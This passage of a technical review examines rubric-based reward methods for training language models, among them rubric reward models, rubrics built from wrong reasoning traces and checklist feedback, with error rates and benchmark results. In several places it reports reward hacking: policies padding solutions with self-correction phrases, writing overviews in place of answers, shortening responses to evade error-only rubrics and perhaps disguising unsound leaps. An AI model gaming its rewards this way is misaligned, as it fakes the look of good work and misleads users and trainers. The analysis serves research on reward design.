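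The difference fits the suspicion but doesn't establish it. Some answers may be easy to guess or to calculate without writing anything down, and a model could guess when its argument fails. The recall rate also varies so much between benchmarks that miracle steps could show a higher rate just because they occur more often on the benchmarks with recoverable answers. If the comparison used the 21 miracle steps and 110 other cases in the table, the 20-point gap is only about twice its standard error.

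Memorisation is still a reasonable guess. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found signs that the training data for Qwen2.5, the previous generation of these models, included problems from MATH-500, AMC and AIME. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their own link to memorisation is indirect, because they cannot trace Qwen3's training data. The abstract of their 2025 preprint referred to memorisation, but the published abstract uses the broader term "answer-recall shortcuts", which includes memorisation.

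### How common false positives are

Stronger models make the same mistakes. Yuan and colleagues collected 32 problems that the outcome-trained model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never by sound reasoning. They gave each problem once to four leading models of 2025, and people checked the solutions. The reasoning was unsound in 4 of 29 correct answers from GPT-5-thinking (14%), 8 of 27 from Gemini-2.5-Pro (30%), 11 of 26 from Claude-4-Sonnet-thinking (42%) and 12 of 25 from o4-mini (48%). The figure for o4-mini may be too high, because that model tended to leave out steps.

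One of the problems asks how many pairs of positive numbers (a, b) satisfy (1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) = 32ab. Claude found one solution by trial and error, tried some other pairs that failed, and answered that there was only one. That answer is correct, but without a proof it is a guess. One short proof uses the fact that each bracket is at least twice the square root of the product of its two terms, so the left side is at least 32ab, with equality only at a = 1/2 and b = 1.

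These percentages don't show how often the four models go wrong in general. The team chose the problems because a smaller model could reach the answer without a valid argument. GPT-5's rate is also based on only 29 answers, so it could be anywhere from about 4% to 32%.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, report nearly the opposite. They had Gemini-2.5-Pro compare models' solutions to MATH-500 problems with reference solutions and found that mismatches between answer and reasoning were extremely rare for every model they tested. Their explanation is that a mathematics problem has so many possible answers that invalid reasoning seldom reaches the right one.

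The choice of benchmark accounts for some of the disagreement. In Yuan and colleagues' human-labelled sample, which mixes the outcome-trained and rubric-trained models, 14% of correct answers were false positives on MATH500, the easiest of the four benchmarks. The share was 41% on AIME, 45% on AMC and 53% on OlympiadBench. But 14% is not "extremely rare", so the models or the strictness of the checking must differ too. A reviewer who counts every missing check for zero will find many more false positives than one who asks whether the main argument works.

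### How the reward model is built

Yuan and colleagues started from 10,000 problems in the public Polaris dataset. They dropped those where Gemini's answer disagreed with the reference answer, since a model that cannot solve a problem is unlikely to write a good marking scheme for it. This left about 9,000 problems and removed some of the hardest.

Gemini then wrote a 10-point rubric for each problem. Gemini's instructions include a hand-written example for proving that four points form a square. In that example, a solution earns 1 point for stating the goal and strategy, 6 for calculating and verifying the necessary properties, and 3 for drawing the conclusion properly. A student who proves only that the four sides are equal cannot get full marks, because the shape might be a rhombus that isn't a square. The criteria have to describe observable actions, so the instructions forbid words such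 as "accuracy" and "rigor". They must also be fair to any valid method, not just the one in a reference solution.

For each problem the team collected solutions from the outcome-trained model and from Gemini, and had Gemini score them against the rubric. People checked 1,320 of these scores and considered 12 too high and 7 too low. The team then took Qwen3-4B-Base, the same small model that it would later train as the policy, and taught it to predict the scores in two stages. It first imitated Gemini's analyses and scores. It then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

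1 − |predicted score − Gemini's score| / 10

so that a prediction of 7 when Gemini gave 9 earned 0.8. The second stage made the scores more accurate and more stable from one run to the next.

The finished reward model reads the problem, the rubric and a solution, then writes a short analysis and gives a whole-number score from 0 to 10. This score, divided by 10, replaces the outcome reward. The rest of the training run is unchanged, with eight rollouts per problem, 200 steps and PPO (proximal policy optimization). Although the rubric has separate items, the policy receives one score for the whole solution, as in the "implicit" variant that worked best for Gunjal and colleagues. A single item can be worth several points, so the items aren't yes-or-no questions.

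### How much of the rubric comes from the failures

Yuan and colleagues have Gemini write each rubric as an ordinary marking scheme for a mathematical proof. Their instructions never mention the six failure modes, and Gemini receives only the new problem, without any of the policy's attempts at it. This supports a weaker claim than their claim that the rubrics are diagnostic tools derived from the taxonomy.

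The taxonomy did influence the general requirements. Requiring sufficient evidence for a proof, as in the rhombus example, works against inductive overgeneralization, and requiring a proof without logical gaps works against miracle steps. But an experienced teacher would probably have asked for both without reading 680 solutions. For the equation in a and b, a scheme written without reading solutions might award points for finding the pair and stating the conclusion. A reviewer who had seen Claude's solution would write "proves that no other pair works" and deduct heavily if that proof were missing. In the square example, by contrast, having no gaps is one of three requirements that share 3 points, so a solution with a miracle step might lose very little credit.

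The team did test one grader that received the taxonomy directly, by giving Qwen3-4B a description of all six failure modes and asking whether each solution was a false positive. Its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was about 0.55, compared with 0.69 for the Rubric Reward Model and 0.38 for ReasonFlux-PRM-7B, an existing model that scores individual steps. The team had trained the Rubric Reward Model on Gemini's scores but had not trained the Qwen3-4B grader, so the comparison doesn't show that problem-specific rubrics beat a list of failure modes. A fair test would train two policies, one with plain marking schemes and one with items written from observed errors.

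The Rubric Reward Model, the best of the three detectors, still misses some false positives. Of the solutions it scored 0, 98.2% were false positives, but so were 17.6% of those it scored a perfect 10. Roughly one in six full rewards therefore goes to an unsound solution, and the reward gives the policy no signal to correct it.

### Results on Verified Pass@N

Standard Pass@N is the chance that at least one of N attempts at a problem ends in the right answer. Verified Pass@N requires the same attempt to have sound reasoning as well. The outcome-trained model's standard score on AIME2024 keeps rising as N grows, but its verified score flattens near N = 64, so many of the extra successes are false positives.

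The rubric-trained model scored higher than the outcome-trained one on all four benchmarks at every N, on both measures. Its largest reported gain was in Verified Pass@1024 on AIME2024, which rose from 26.7% to 62.6%, equivalent to a rise from 8 to about 19 of the benchmark's 30 problems. The team estimated each score from 2N solutions per problem, or 2,048 at N = 1024. A problem with only one sound solution among the 2,048 would count as half solved, because a random half of the attempts has an even chance of including it. The measure shows whether the model can ever find a sound solution, but very little about how often a user would see one.

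Gemini-2.5-Pro verifies the solutions, but it also drafted the taxonomy, wrote the rubrics and supplied the scores that trained the reward model. In principle that makes it a poor reference judge, so the human check matters. People labelled 859 solutions that had correct answers. Gemini caught 295 of the 304 false positives (97%) but also flagged 93 of the 555 sound solutions. The 98% precision that Yuan and colleagues report is for the solutions Gemini passed. Almost a quarter of the solutions it flagged were sound. Its specificity of 83% is below the 90% target in Husain and Shankar's toolkit.

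This harshness affects both models about equally, since Gemini wrongly flagged 17% of the rubric-trained model's sound solutions and 16% of the outcome-trained model's. The false positives it missed are more of a concern at N = 1024, where a problem can produce dozens of unsound solutions and missing just one can change the result. If Gemini misses each with an independent probability of 3%, it has a 60% chance of missing at least one of 30. However, eight of the nine false positives it missed came from the outcome-trained model, so these misses probably make the reported gain too small.

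The other main result is a 71% drop in miracle steps, from 175 to 50. Neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113 and unverified assumptions from 213 to 167, while outcome irrelevance rose from 67 to 118. Yuan and colleagues attribute the rise to the longer solutions that rubric training produces, which leave more room for mistakes that don't affect the answer. On the moving-point problem, for example, the rubric-trained model proved that two rounds cancel out and answered correctly, then made an arithmetic mistake while double-checking.

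These counts include only solutions that Gemini gave less than a perfect rubric score. Yuan and colleagues left out the rest, reasoning that a rubric reward cannot correct an error the rubric doesn't detect. That is a sensible way to study what the reward can influence, but it biases the result in the reward's favor. If the policy had learned to disguise some of its leaps well enough to earn a 10, the count would have fallen as though the policy had stopped making them.

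The human labels have no such filter, and they show a smaller improvement. With four attempts per problem from each model, people found 152 false positives among the outcome-trained model's 403 correct answers and 153 among the rubric-trained model's 457. The share fell from 38% to 33%, a difference that chance could explain. Sound solutions rose 21%, from 251 to 304. Rubric training seems to have made the policy better at mathematics and changed the kinds of mistakes it makes, but it did not reduce the number of false positives at four attempts per problem.

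The trends in the main comparison also held for an 8-billion-parameter policy and on the full MATH500 and OlympiadBench sets, of which the main experiments used 50 problems each. Yuan and colleagues compared the step-scoring model and the taxonomy-based grader with their own reward model only as detectors, not as rewards, so there is no evidence on how well either would train a policy. They acknowledge that the method depends on a strong outside model, that they tested it only in mathematics, and that the reward model stays fixed while the policy changes. As the policy improves, it may find valid arguments that the reward model undervalues.

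### One score for many steps

A rubric score for the whole solution shares a weakness with an outcome reward because it gives every step the same credit. Xie and colleagues instead assign credit to each step separately. A judge links each rubric item to a numbered step, and the training algorithm compares that step's score with the scores for the same step in other rollouts. It then adds the result to an ordinary outcome reward, but only for the words in that step.

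Training Qwen3-8B on outcomes alone gave an average accuracy of 67.3% across six benchmarks. A single rubric score raised this to 69.0%, and scores for individual steps raised it to 72.5%. On AIME 2025, the number of problems with a correct answer and no wrong step rose from 10 to 14, though the sample is small. Without the comparison of steps across rollouts, accuracy fell to 56.8%.

Xie and colleagues also found that when the model was trained with a single rubric score, 48.1% of its solutions looped, meaning they repeated or rechecked earlier work. With step scores, 26.5% did. They attribute this to the single score rewarding visible effort. But the untrained model looped more, at 56.8%, and their comparison of looping rates doesn't include a model trained only on outcomes. The average number of self-correction phrases per solution is a clearer sign of reward hacking. It rose from 0.9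 in the untrained model to 25.4 with the single score.

Scoring the process doesn't remove the need to check the answer. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that step scores can reward fluent solutions with wrong answers, and it recommends using them only to compare solutions within the limits set by the outcome. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) also favours combining process and outcome rewards, but its evidence comes from single training runs with a very small model and 45 test problems. In the main experiment by Yuan and colleagues, the reward model never receives the known answer, so a persuasive solution with the wrong result loses points only if the reward model detects the error or the rubric happens to state the right answer. They also tried a reward that was three quarters rubric score and one quarter outcome, which would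 still favour correct answers when the reward model misses an error.

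## Extracting rubric items automatically from wrong reasoning traces

Unlike the mathematics rubrics in the previous section, which a model wrote without seeing any of the policy's attempts, the rubric in *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (Sanders, Weir and colleagues, 2026) is built from failed attempts. A language model reads traces that ended in a wrong answer and names the errors in a list that serves as the rubric. A judge then checks new traces against the list. The team, from Johns Hopkins University and Amazon Web Services, wants to train models on hard technical problems without having the correct answer to every one.

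### From a wrong trace to a rubric item

The pipeline starts with problems that have known solutions. It compares each trace's final answer with the solution and passes only the wrong traces to the next step.

Reasoning models try out ideas and drop them, so a long trace can contain mistakes that never reach the answer. A model therefore compresses each trace to the steps that influenced the result. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then receives the compressed trace, the problem and the correct solution, and names the errors that would explain the wrong answer. It stores each error in three fields. The example here is invented:

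| Field | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description (under 25 words) | States the error | Puts gauge pressure into the ideal gas law, which needs absolute pressure. |
| Keyword | Picks out traces where the error could occur | Ideal gas law |
| Verification details | Explain how to recognise the error | The trace uses a gauge reading as P in PV = nRT and never adds atmospheric pressure. |

A gauge shows how far the pressure in a tank exceeds that of the surrounding air. If it reads 2 bar, the gas is at about 3 bar, so a trace that uses 2 bar underestimates the amount of gas by a third.

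Another model call merges related keywords. The finished rubrics had 296 items under 90 keywords for chemical engineering and 234 under 89 for coding. The mathematics rubric had 250 items under 169 keywords, because the team did not merge keywords for mathematics, where there were few types of problem. The pipeline includes no human review of the items, although four PhD students checked the mathematics taxonomy.

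### Grading in two passes

In the first pass, the judge reads the compressed trace and the full list of keywords and picks those that fit. The keywords are broad because the judge never sees the items stored under a keyword it misses. In the second pass, it receives only the items under the chosen keywords, each with the trace it came from as an example, and decides which ones apply. For a new problem about gas in a tank, it would pick "ideal gas law", check the gauge-pressure item, and skip any items about heat exchangers.

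If even one item applies, the trace counts as wrong:

reward = 1 if no item applies, and 0 otherwise

The rubric has no weights or partial credit because it is meant to contain only errors that are very likely to make the final answer wrong. Using gauge pressure makes the answer wrong no matter how good the other steps are, but a weighted sum would let the good steps make up for it.

### How well the rubric detects wrong answers

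Sanders and colleagues first tested the rubrics as detectors, without training anything. The coding traces came from SWE-Bench, where a model must fix real problems reported on GitHub and unit tests check whether the fix works. The mathematics problems came from NuminaMath, a collection of school and competition problems, and the chemical engineering questions came from the NaturalReasoning dataset. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote each rubric from about 80% of the traces and judged the rest, once with the rubric and once with a plain prompt.

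The main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of wrong traces caught and the share of correct traces passed. Guessing scores 0.5. Sanders and colleagues call the share of wrong traces caught "specificity", although it corresponds to sensitivity as defined for product teams earlier. The counts in this table follow by arithmetic from their published rates and the sizes of the test sets:

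| Subject | Judge | Wrong traces caught | Correct traces flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Plain | 5 of 41 (12%) | 0 of 32 (0%) | 0.561 |
| Coding | With rubric | 26 of 41 (63%) | 9 of 32 (28%) | 0.677 |
| Mathematics | Plain | 5 of 31 (16%) | 8 of 93 (9%) | 0.538 |
| Mathematics | With rubric | 19 of 31 (61%) | 41 of 93 (44%) | 0.586 |
| Chemical engineering | Plain | 80 of 103 (78%) | 23 of 55 (42%) | 0.679 |
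| Chemical engineering | With rubric | 85 of 103 (83%) | 22 of 55 (40%) | 0.712 |

In coding and mathematics, the plain judge passed nearly every trace, and adding the rubric made it flag far more. In mathematics it flagged too many, as 41 of the 60 flagged traces had the right answer. With the rubric, the judge was correct on 71 of the 124 traces, compared with 90 without it. Balanced accuracy still rose because it gives the 31 wrong traces as much total weight as the 93 correct ones.

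The test sets are so small that chance could explain the gains in mathematics and chemical engineering. The coding gain is about twice its standard error, but it did not carry over to another model. When Qwen3-235b both wrote the rubric and did the judging, balanced accuracy in coding fell from 0.634 to 0.536. In chemical engineering, Qwen did better with the rubric, catching 48% of wrong traces instead of 27%, but it also flagged 13% of correct traces instead of 7%.

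The team also tried a mixture of philosophy and psychology questions, but the rubric barely changed balanced accuracy (0.571 without it and 0.567 with it). They suggest that the two subjects have very different kinds of error, and that reliably labeling the traces as correct or wrong requires expert help.

### Why a long rubric flags correct traces

Under the any-match rule, every extra item is another chance to flag a correct trace. If the judge wrongly matches each of n items with probability q, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

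1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If the judge checks 250 items per trace, a per-item error rate (q) of 0.23% is enough to produce false alarms on 44% of correct traces, the rate in mathematics. Keeping false alarms to 5% would require a q of about 0.02%, or one mistake in 5,000 checks. The actual q is probably higher than 0.23%, because the keyword pass reduces the number of items the judge has to check. If the pass left 25 items per trace, a q of 0.23% would produce false alarms on only 6% of correct traces.

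Sanders and colleagues repeated the test with shorter rubrics. In chemical engineering, a 25-item rubric caught 26% of the wrong traces and flagged 13% of the correct ones. A 100-item rubric caught 66% and flagged 35%, and the full 296-item rubric caught 83% and flagged 40%. A developer in this field has to choose between missing most errors and penalising a large share of correct work.

Coding didn't follow this pattern. A rubric of 25 items caught 76% of wrong traces and flagged half of the correct ones, while the full rubric caught 63% and flagged 28%. The full rubric includes those 25 items, so it would have flagged at least as many traces if the judge had treated each item separately. The judge's verdict on one item must therefore depend on which other items are in the rubric. A team that tests items one at a time may get different results when it combines them.

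Some false alarms are judging mistakes. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) gives examples of judges overlooking what a rubric item requires or adding requirements. In one example, Claude Opus 4.7 marked an answer as failing even though it described the relevant GitHub filters, because the answer did not call them a necessary measure.

In other cases the judge may be right about the error even though the final answer is correct. Xie and colleagues found that solutions that reach the correct answer can still contain wrong steps. A model may also notice a mistake and fix it. *Reasoning Jury* (2026), which uses a model to build its own taxonomy of reasoning errors, has a separate category for self-corrected errors that do not affect later steps. Sanders and colleagues label traces only by their final answers, so they count a false alarm when the judge flags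 an unsound solution that ends correctly. Some of the 41 flagged mathematics traces may be of this kind, but Sanders and colleagues report no manual check.

In mathematics, asking the judge to confirm its matches halved the share of correct traces it flagged, from 44% to 22%, but also cut the share of wrong traces it caught from 61% to 13%. The judge was then more likely to flag a correct trace than a wrong one.

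The judge also struggled on the training traces the items came from, where it used the rubric to catch only 44% of the wrong traces in coding, 43% in mathematics and 66% in chemical engineering. Claude wrote the items with access to the correct solution, which the judge does not have. That matters little for the gauge-pressure item, because the mistake is visible in the trace. An item such as "uses the wrong heat capacity" would be much harder to apply, since the judge would have to know the right value. Rubric items of this kind should describe something a grader can see without the solution.

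### Training with the rubric as the reward

A judge that makes many mistakes can still provide a useful reward if correct traces pass more often than wrong ones. In the mathematics test, 91% of correct traces and 84% of wrong ones passed the plain judge, a gap of 8 percentage points when calculated before rounding. With the rubric, 56% of correct traces and 39% of wrong ones passed, a gap of 17 points. Correct work would therefore gain a larger average advantage, although the rewards would be noisier.

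For the training experiment, the team fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on about 1,600 problems with solutions. They collected 200 wrong traces from this model and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a rubric from them, so the items describe the model's own mistakes. They then trained the model on 1,400 other problems with DAPO, a relative of GRPO, using the cheaper Amazon Nova Lite as the judge. They skipped the compression step because the model's traces were short. Each training step took little longer than with the plain judge.

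| Reward | Mathematics: correct answers | Coding: correct patches | Coding: completed patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 5.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Plain judge | 10.5% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Judge with rubric | 15.2% | 2.5% | 20.0% |
| Gold answers | 16.1% | Not tested | Not tested |

The "+45%" in the paper's abstract is the relative increase in mathematics from 10.5% to 15.2%, or about 16 more problems out of 340. The gap between the rubric and gold answers is about three problems.

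Each figure is the best result from evaluations run every ten training steps on the same problems the table reports. Picking the highest of many noisy readings exaggerates performance, especially when a run is unstable. A developer without answers to a validation set could not choose the best stopping point this way.

The coding result is weak, since 2.5% of the 80 test problems is only two correct patches. A "completed" patch only has to be non-empty and run without an execution error, and at least 14 of the 16 completed patches did not fix the reported problem. The team did not train on gold results for coding because running the unit tests during training was too resource-intensive.

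The claim that the method needs less than 20% as many gold labels is based on comparing the 200 wrong traces with the 1,400 training problems. That comparison excludes the fine-tuning solutions, which every version of the policy used. If those are included, the rubric method needed about 1,800 labelled problems and the gold-answer method about 3,000, so the saving is about 40% rather than more than 80%.

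A rubric that lists only errors also has an obvious loophole, because a trace that contains almost nothing will match almost nothing. During training the policy's responses became much shorter, at around the time it reached its best performance. Sanders and colleagues tried subtracting a penalty for very short responses:

penalty = max(0, (200 − length) / 200)

A response of length 50 would lose 0.75, and one of length 200 or more would lose nothing. The penalty made validation accuracy more stable and raised its best value by 4.7 points. The paper reports that the improved model scored 3.8 points above the one trained on gold answers, so the improved model's accuracy must have been about 19.9%. The 15.2% in the table appears to come from the run without the penalty.

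The imperfect judge surprisingly did better than the gold answers, but the two runs aren't directly comparable because the gold-answer run had no length penalty. Gold answers also give a weak policy little to learn from. If the policy solves 5.5% of problems, all eight rollouts in a group will be wrong at least 64% of the time, and their relative scores will be zero. A judge that passes some of them creates score differences the policy can learn from, though some of those differences are mistaken.

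The team cut off mathematics responses at about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), so the policy may have improved partly by learning to finish within that limit. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that writes long traces, scored only 15.5% under the same limit.

The experiment nearly tests the conjecture by Gunjal and colleagues that useful pitfall items require knowledge of the policy's actual errors. To settle it, the experiment would also need to compare the trace-based rubric with one that Claude wrote by imagining likely errors, without reading any traces. Claude is a stronger model than Nova Lite, so the trace-based rubric may have helped simply by passing on some of Claude's knowledge of mathematics and programming.

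### Principles from preference labels

Working backwards to a list is an idea Sanders and colleagues took from *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024). In ordinary Constitutional AI, developers write a set of principles, called a constitution, and a language model uses it to judge replies. *Inverse Constitutional AI* starts with people's choices between pairs of replies and looks for a short list of principles that lets a model reproduce as many of those choices as possible.

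A model is given each pair and the person's choice, and proposes principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". A program clusters similar principles and keeps one from each cluster. The model then applies each remaining principle to the pairs, voting for the first reply, the second, or neither if the principle isn't relevant. The program discards principles that don't help predict the choices or are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top few.

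Findeis and colleagues reversed the human choices in AlpacaEval, a dataset of paired replies, so that GPT-4o's default preferences would mislead it. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices without a constitution and 66% with one drawn from 65 other pairs. The constitution brought no improvement on the original choices, which GPT-4o already predicted well.

Removing the testing and filtering steps did more damage than any other change tested. The pipeline for wrong traces has no equivalent steps, although its training data include correct traces on which a team could test each item. Such a test would expose items that often match sound work. It would be less useful for finding items that rarely do so, because an item that wrongly matches 0.23% of traces would match about one of the 476 mathematics training traces. The 10% relevance rule would also be unsuitable, since it would delete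 most of a rubric of specific errors.

Preference labels cover tasks with no correct answer, but they also record people's biases. In the Chatbot Arena data, a principle favouring "overly lengthy" replies matched 57% of the choices it applied to. This principle helps explain what people chose, but as a rubric item it would train a model to pad its replies.

Findeis and colleagues caution that a principle can predict people's choices without being the reason for them, and that several different constitutions may fit the same data. Similarly, an error Claude names in a wrong trace may be a plausible explanation for the wrong answer without having caused it. A team could check this by correcting only the named step, letting the model continue from there several times, and seeing whether it reaches the right answer more often.

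## Writing criteria by comparing worse and better answers

Sanders and colleagues could name the error in a wrong trace because they had the correct solution to compare it with. A request for a cover letter has no correct solution, but some answers are worse than others, and the faults of the worse ones can supply the rubric items. Viswanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, wrote rubrics this way for 130,000 real instructions and trained a model with them. In their method, Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback (RLCF), a checklist is a rubric of weighted yes-or-no questions.

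### Listing the ways an answer can fail

The instructions come from WildChat. Four small versions of the open model Qwen2.5, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, produce answers of varying quality to each instruction. A version with 72 billion parameters then reads these answers and lists every way an answer could fail. It turns each failure into a question that a good answer passes and gives each question a weight from 0 to 100. Viswanathan and colleagues call the dataset WildChecklists.

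For the instruction "make a sentence with 'dense'", the checklist has two questions: whether the text contains the word (weight 100) and whether it is a coherent, grammatical sentence (weight 75). Anyone could write the first question from the instruction alone, but it is easy to take grammar for granted until a very small model writes something ungrammatical.

In the simpler method, the large model writes the checklist from the instruction alone, which can produce a list that just repeats the instruction. Viswanathan and colleagues used both methods to write checklists for InFoBench, a benchmark of 500 instructions with detailed requirements. They reviewed 50 pairs of checklists by hand and preferred the one written with candidate answers in 28 pairs (56%) and the other in 19 (38%), a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4o reviewed all 500 pairs and preferred the same method by 51%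 to 41%. This margin is smaller but much more reliable because it comes from ten times as many pairs.

Human reviewers rated the checklists written with candidate answers as more comprehensive than those written without them (82 versus 74), but GPT-4o rated them as less comprehensive (65 versus 69). The paper describes the trends as consistent, but on this measure they are opposite. Candidate answers should also help most with comprehensiveness, because their purpose is to reveal requirements that the instruction doesn't suggest.

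### Turning a checklist into training data

The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, writes two answers to each instruction, and the 72-billion-parameter model judges both on every question. Although the questions are worded as yes-or-no, the judge gives a number from 0 to 100. The pipeline averages 25 of these numbers per question to reduce noise.

Language models are bad at some simple checks, such as whether a text contains the letter R at least three times. For these, a model writes a short program, but only if code can settle the question exactly. The program gives a score of 0 or 100, which the pipeline averages with the judge's score. An answer that fails an exact check can therefore still get about 50 on that item if the judge wrongly passes it.

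The averaging also protects against checks that are too shallow. One instruction asked for a Spanish translation of a greeting, and one answer was a jumble of fragments in several scripts. The program and a judge without a checklist both gave it 100. With the checklist, the judge gave it 0 and gave the correct translation 95.

A weighted average of the items gives each answer one score. The pipeline keeps the 40% of pairs whose answers differ most on at least one item and marks the higher-scoring answer as chosen and the other as rejected. It then trains the policy on these stored pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises

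loss = −log σ(β × (Δchosen − Δrejected))

Each Δ is the change in that answer's log-probability since training began, β is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training therefore makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

The formula doesn't use the checklist scores, so a pair scored 90 and 30 counts as much as a pair scored 61 and 60. This is a good reason to drop near-ties. Filtering pairs by the difference in overall score instead worked about as well, but keeping only 10% of the pairs made the results much worse under either filter.

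Training took about three hours on a machine with eight GPUs, and grading took 92 hours. Using five scores per question instead of 25 cut grading to 40 hours. Results on two benchmarks were similar, but gains on a third, FollowBench, became less consistent.

### The universal criterion

In early experiments, the trained model sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. The invented example below shows how this can earn reward. A user asks for an email to a landlord about a broken boiler. One answer is the email, and the other reads, "The email should politely ask your landlord to repair the boiler and give Friday as the deadline."

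| Item | Weight | Email | Overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the boiler repair | 100 | 95 | 90 |
| Gives Friday as the deadline | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Is polite | 75 | 85 | 90 |
| **Score from these items** | | **90.5** | **91.8** |
| Universal criterion | 100 | 95 | 20 |
| **Score with the universal criterion** | | **91.7** | **72.7** |

Without a universal criterion, the overview wins narrowly and DPO trains the policy to write more like it. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore added one to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100. It requires an answer to address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic information, and to use a tone that suits the context. An earlier team handled a similar problem by always adding three hand-picked instructions to its reward model.

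The small models' answers probably gave the checklist writer no reason to rule out overviews, because no checklist had yet rewarded that kind of answer. Training caused the failure, so somebody had to look at the trained model's outputs to find it. Viswanathan and colleagues don't report how often it happened or how much the new item reduced it.

The item also combines two requirements, although each question was meant to cover only one. A low score therefore doesn't show whether the answer was indirect or had the wrong tone. Both requirements also appear in the judge's general instructions, so they may affect its scores on the other items.

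### Results with and without candidate answers

The team tested the trained models on five benchmarks. IFEval uses programs to check requirements such as format, and its column in the table averages the benchmark's four published measures. InFoBench has a judge check many kinds of requirements. FollowBench adds up to five constraints to an instruction, and the table gives the share of answers that met all of them. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval use general requests and measure how often a judge prefers the trained model's answers over those of a GPT-4 model.

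| Source of the training signal | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.4 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Checklist from the instruction alone | 75.8 | 84.3 | 72.8 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Checklist from candidate answers | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

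RLCF with candidate answers improved all five results. Using the same judge without a checklist made all five worse, so the gain can't come from the large judge model alone.

The paper's title is an overstatement, though. Skywork, a conventional reward model trained on preferences, did far better than checklists on AlpacaEval and slightly better on Arena-Hard. Correcting for answer length narrows its AlpacaEval lead to 41.5 versus 37.1. Checklists did better than reward models on instructions with detailed requirements, which are what checklists describe, but not on general requests.

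The last two rows of the table compare a checklist writer that saw candidate answers with one that saw only the instruction. This is the closest the table comes to the comparison missing from Gunjal and colleagues and from Sanders and colleagues. Seeing answers made no difference on InFoBench, where RLCF gained the most, but added 2.5 points on FollowBench. On IFEval, training with the checklist written from the instruction alone made the model worse, while training with the one written from candidate answers improved it slightly.

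This is moderate support for reading failures first. Viswanathan and colleagues warn that IFEval results vary somewhat between models, so small differences on it are probably noise. The failures also came from four small models, and only the largest was the same size as the policy. Candidates written by the policy itself might have made a bigger difference.

The method worked less well on the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had no earlier training in following instructions. On FollowBench, RLCF brought it to 51.7, while training it to imitate WildChat answers brought it to 55.8. Removing the programs from the grading raised the base model's RLCF score to 55.3 but lowered the instruction-tuned model's from 75.3 to 73.8, so the programs don't always help.

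The checklist reward is also worse than Skywork at predicting which of two answers people prefer. On the difficult chat questions in RewardBench, it was right 81% of the time, compared with 90% for Skywork. The team wrote the checklists for this test without candidate answers, so the test doesn't measure the full method. Still, training with Skywork produced the worse policy on three of the five benchmarks, so a rubric that predicts preferences well may not be the best one to train with.

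### Discarding rubrics that contradict the preference label

*OpenRubrics*, by Liu, Xu and colleagues, is a collection of rubrics for about 36,000 instructions. The main test of these rubrics is how well they predict which answer is preferred. A language model writes each rubric after reading two answers labeled as better and worse. One instruction is to rewrite "I was delighted to hear from you" in the negative. The preferred answer is "I was not delighted to hear from you", and the rejected one is "I did not hear from you."

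The model derives a hard rule from the instruction: the sentence must be in the negative form. Both answers satisfy this rule. The model also derives two principles by comparing the answers, that the rewrite should preserve the original meaning while negating it and that it should keep the sentence's structure. The rejected answer fails both principles because it says that no message arrived, when the original sentence was about the writer's delight.

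The same language model then compares the two answers again, this time using the rubric. If it picks the rejected answer, the pipeline discards the rubric. With more than two ranked answers, the model must use the rubric to order at least half of the pairs correctly, and the pipeline keeps only the correctly ordered pairs.

This check removes rubrics that are clearly wrong, but it is a weak test of the rest. With two answers to compare, a model guessing at random would pass half of the rubrics. The rubric writer has also already seen which answer won, so a rubric can pass by describing an accidental feature of the winner, such as its length. *Inverse Constitutional AI* tests each principle on many pairs, which makes such features easier to detect. Another weakness is that *OpenRubrics* checks each rubric as a whole, so one good item can let several useless ones pass.

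The labels also contain errors. For the science and medical data, Liu and colleagues had existing reward models rank the answers, so a rubric that agrees with such a label may only restate a reward model's preference.

They used the filtered rubrics to fine-tune two copies of Qwen3-8B. The first writes a rubric from the instruction alone, and the second uses that rubric to choose between two answers. Writing a rubric for a new instruction therefore doesn't require candidate answers, but the first model has to use what it learned in training to predict how answers are likely to differ.

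The pair of models averaged 70.1% across the benchmarks for choosing the better answer. The best comparable 7-billion-parameter model averaged 61.7%, and Qwen3-8B without the fine-tuning averaged 57.7%. The fine-tuning helped, but these figures don't show how much of the gain came from contrasting two answers. Liu and colleagues also report that training policies with the new reward model improved the policies' instruction-following and medical results.

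### Separating excellent answers from good ones

The choice of answers to compare determines which differences the rubric can describe. RLCF uses small models, so its checklists may contain many items that a strong policy always passes. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that reward errors matter most at the top of the scale, where the reward fails to distinguish excellent answers from merely great ones. It identifies this failure as the key cause of over-optimization, in which a policy's reward goes up while its answers get worse.

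A calculation with invented numbers shows why the top of the reward range matters so much. When training maximises average reward minus β × KL, the ideal result multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward / β) and rescales the total to 1. Suppose β is 0.1 and, before training, 90% of the policy's answers are poor (true reward 0), 9% are good (0.8) and 1% are excellent (1).

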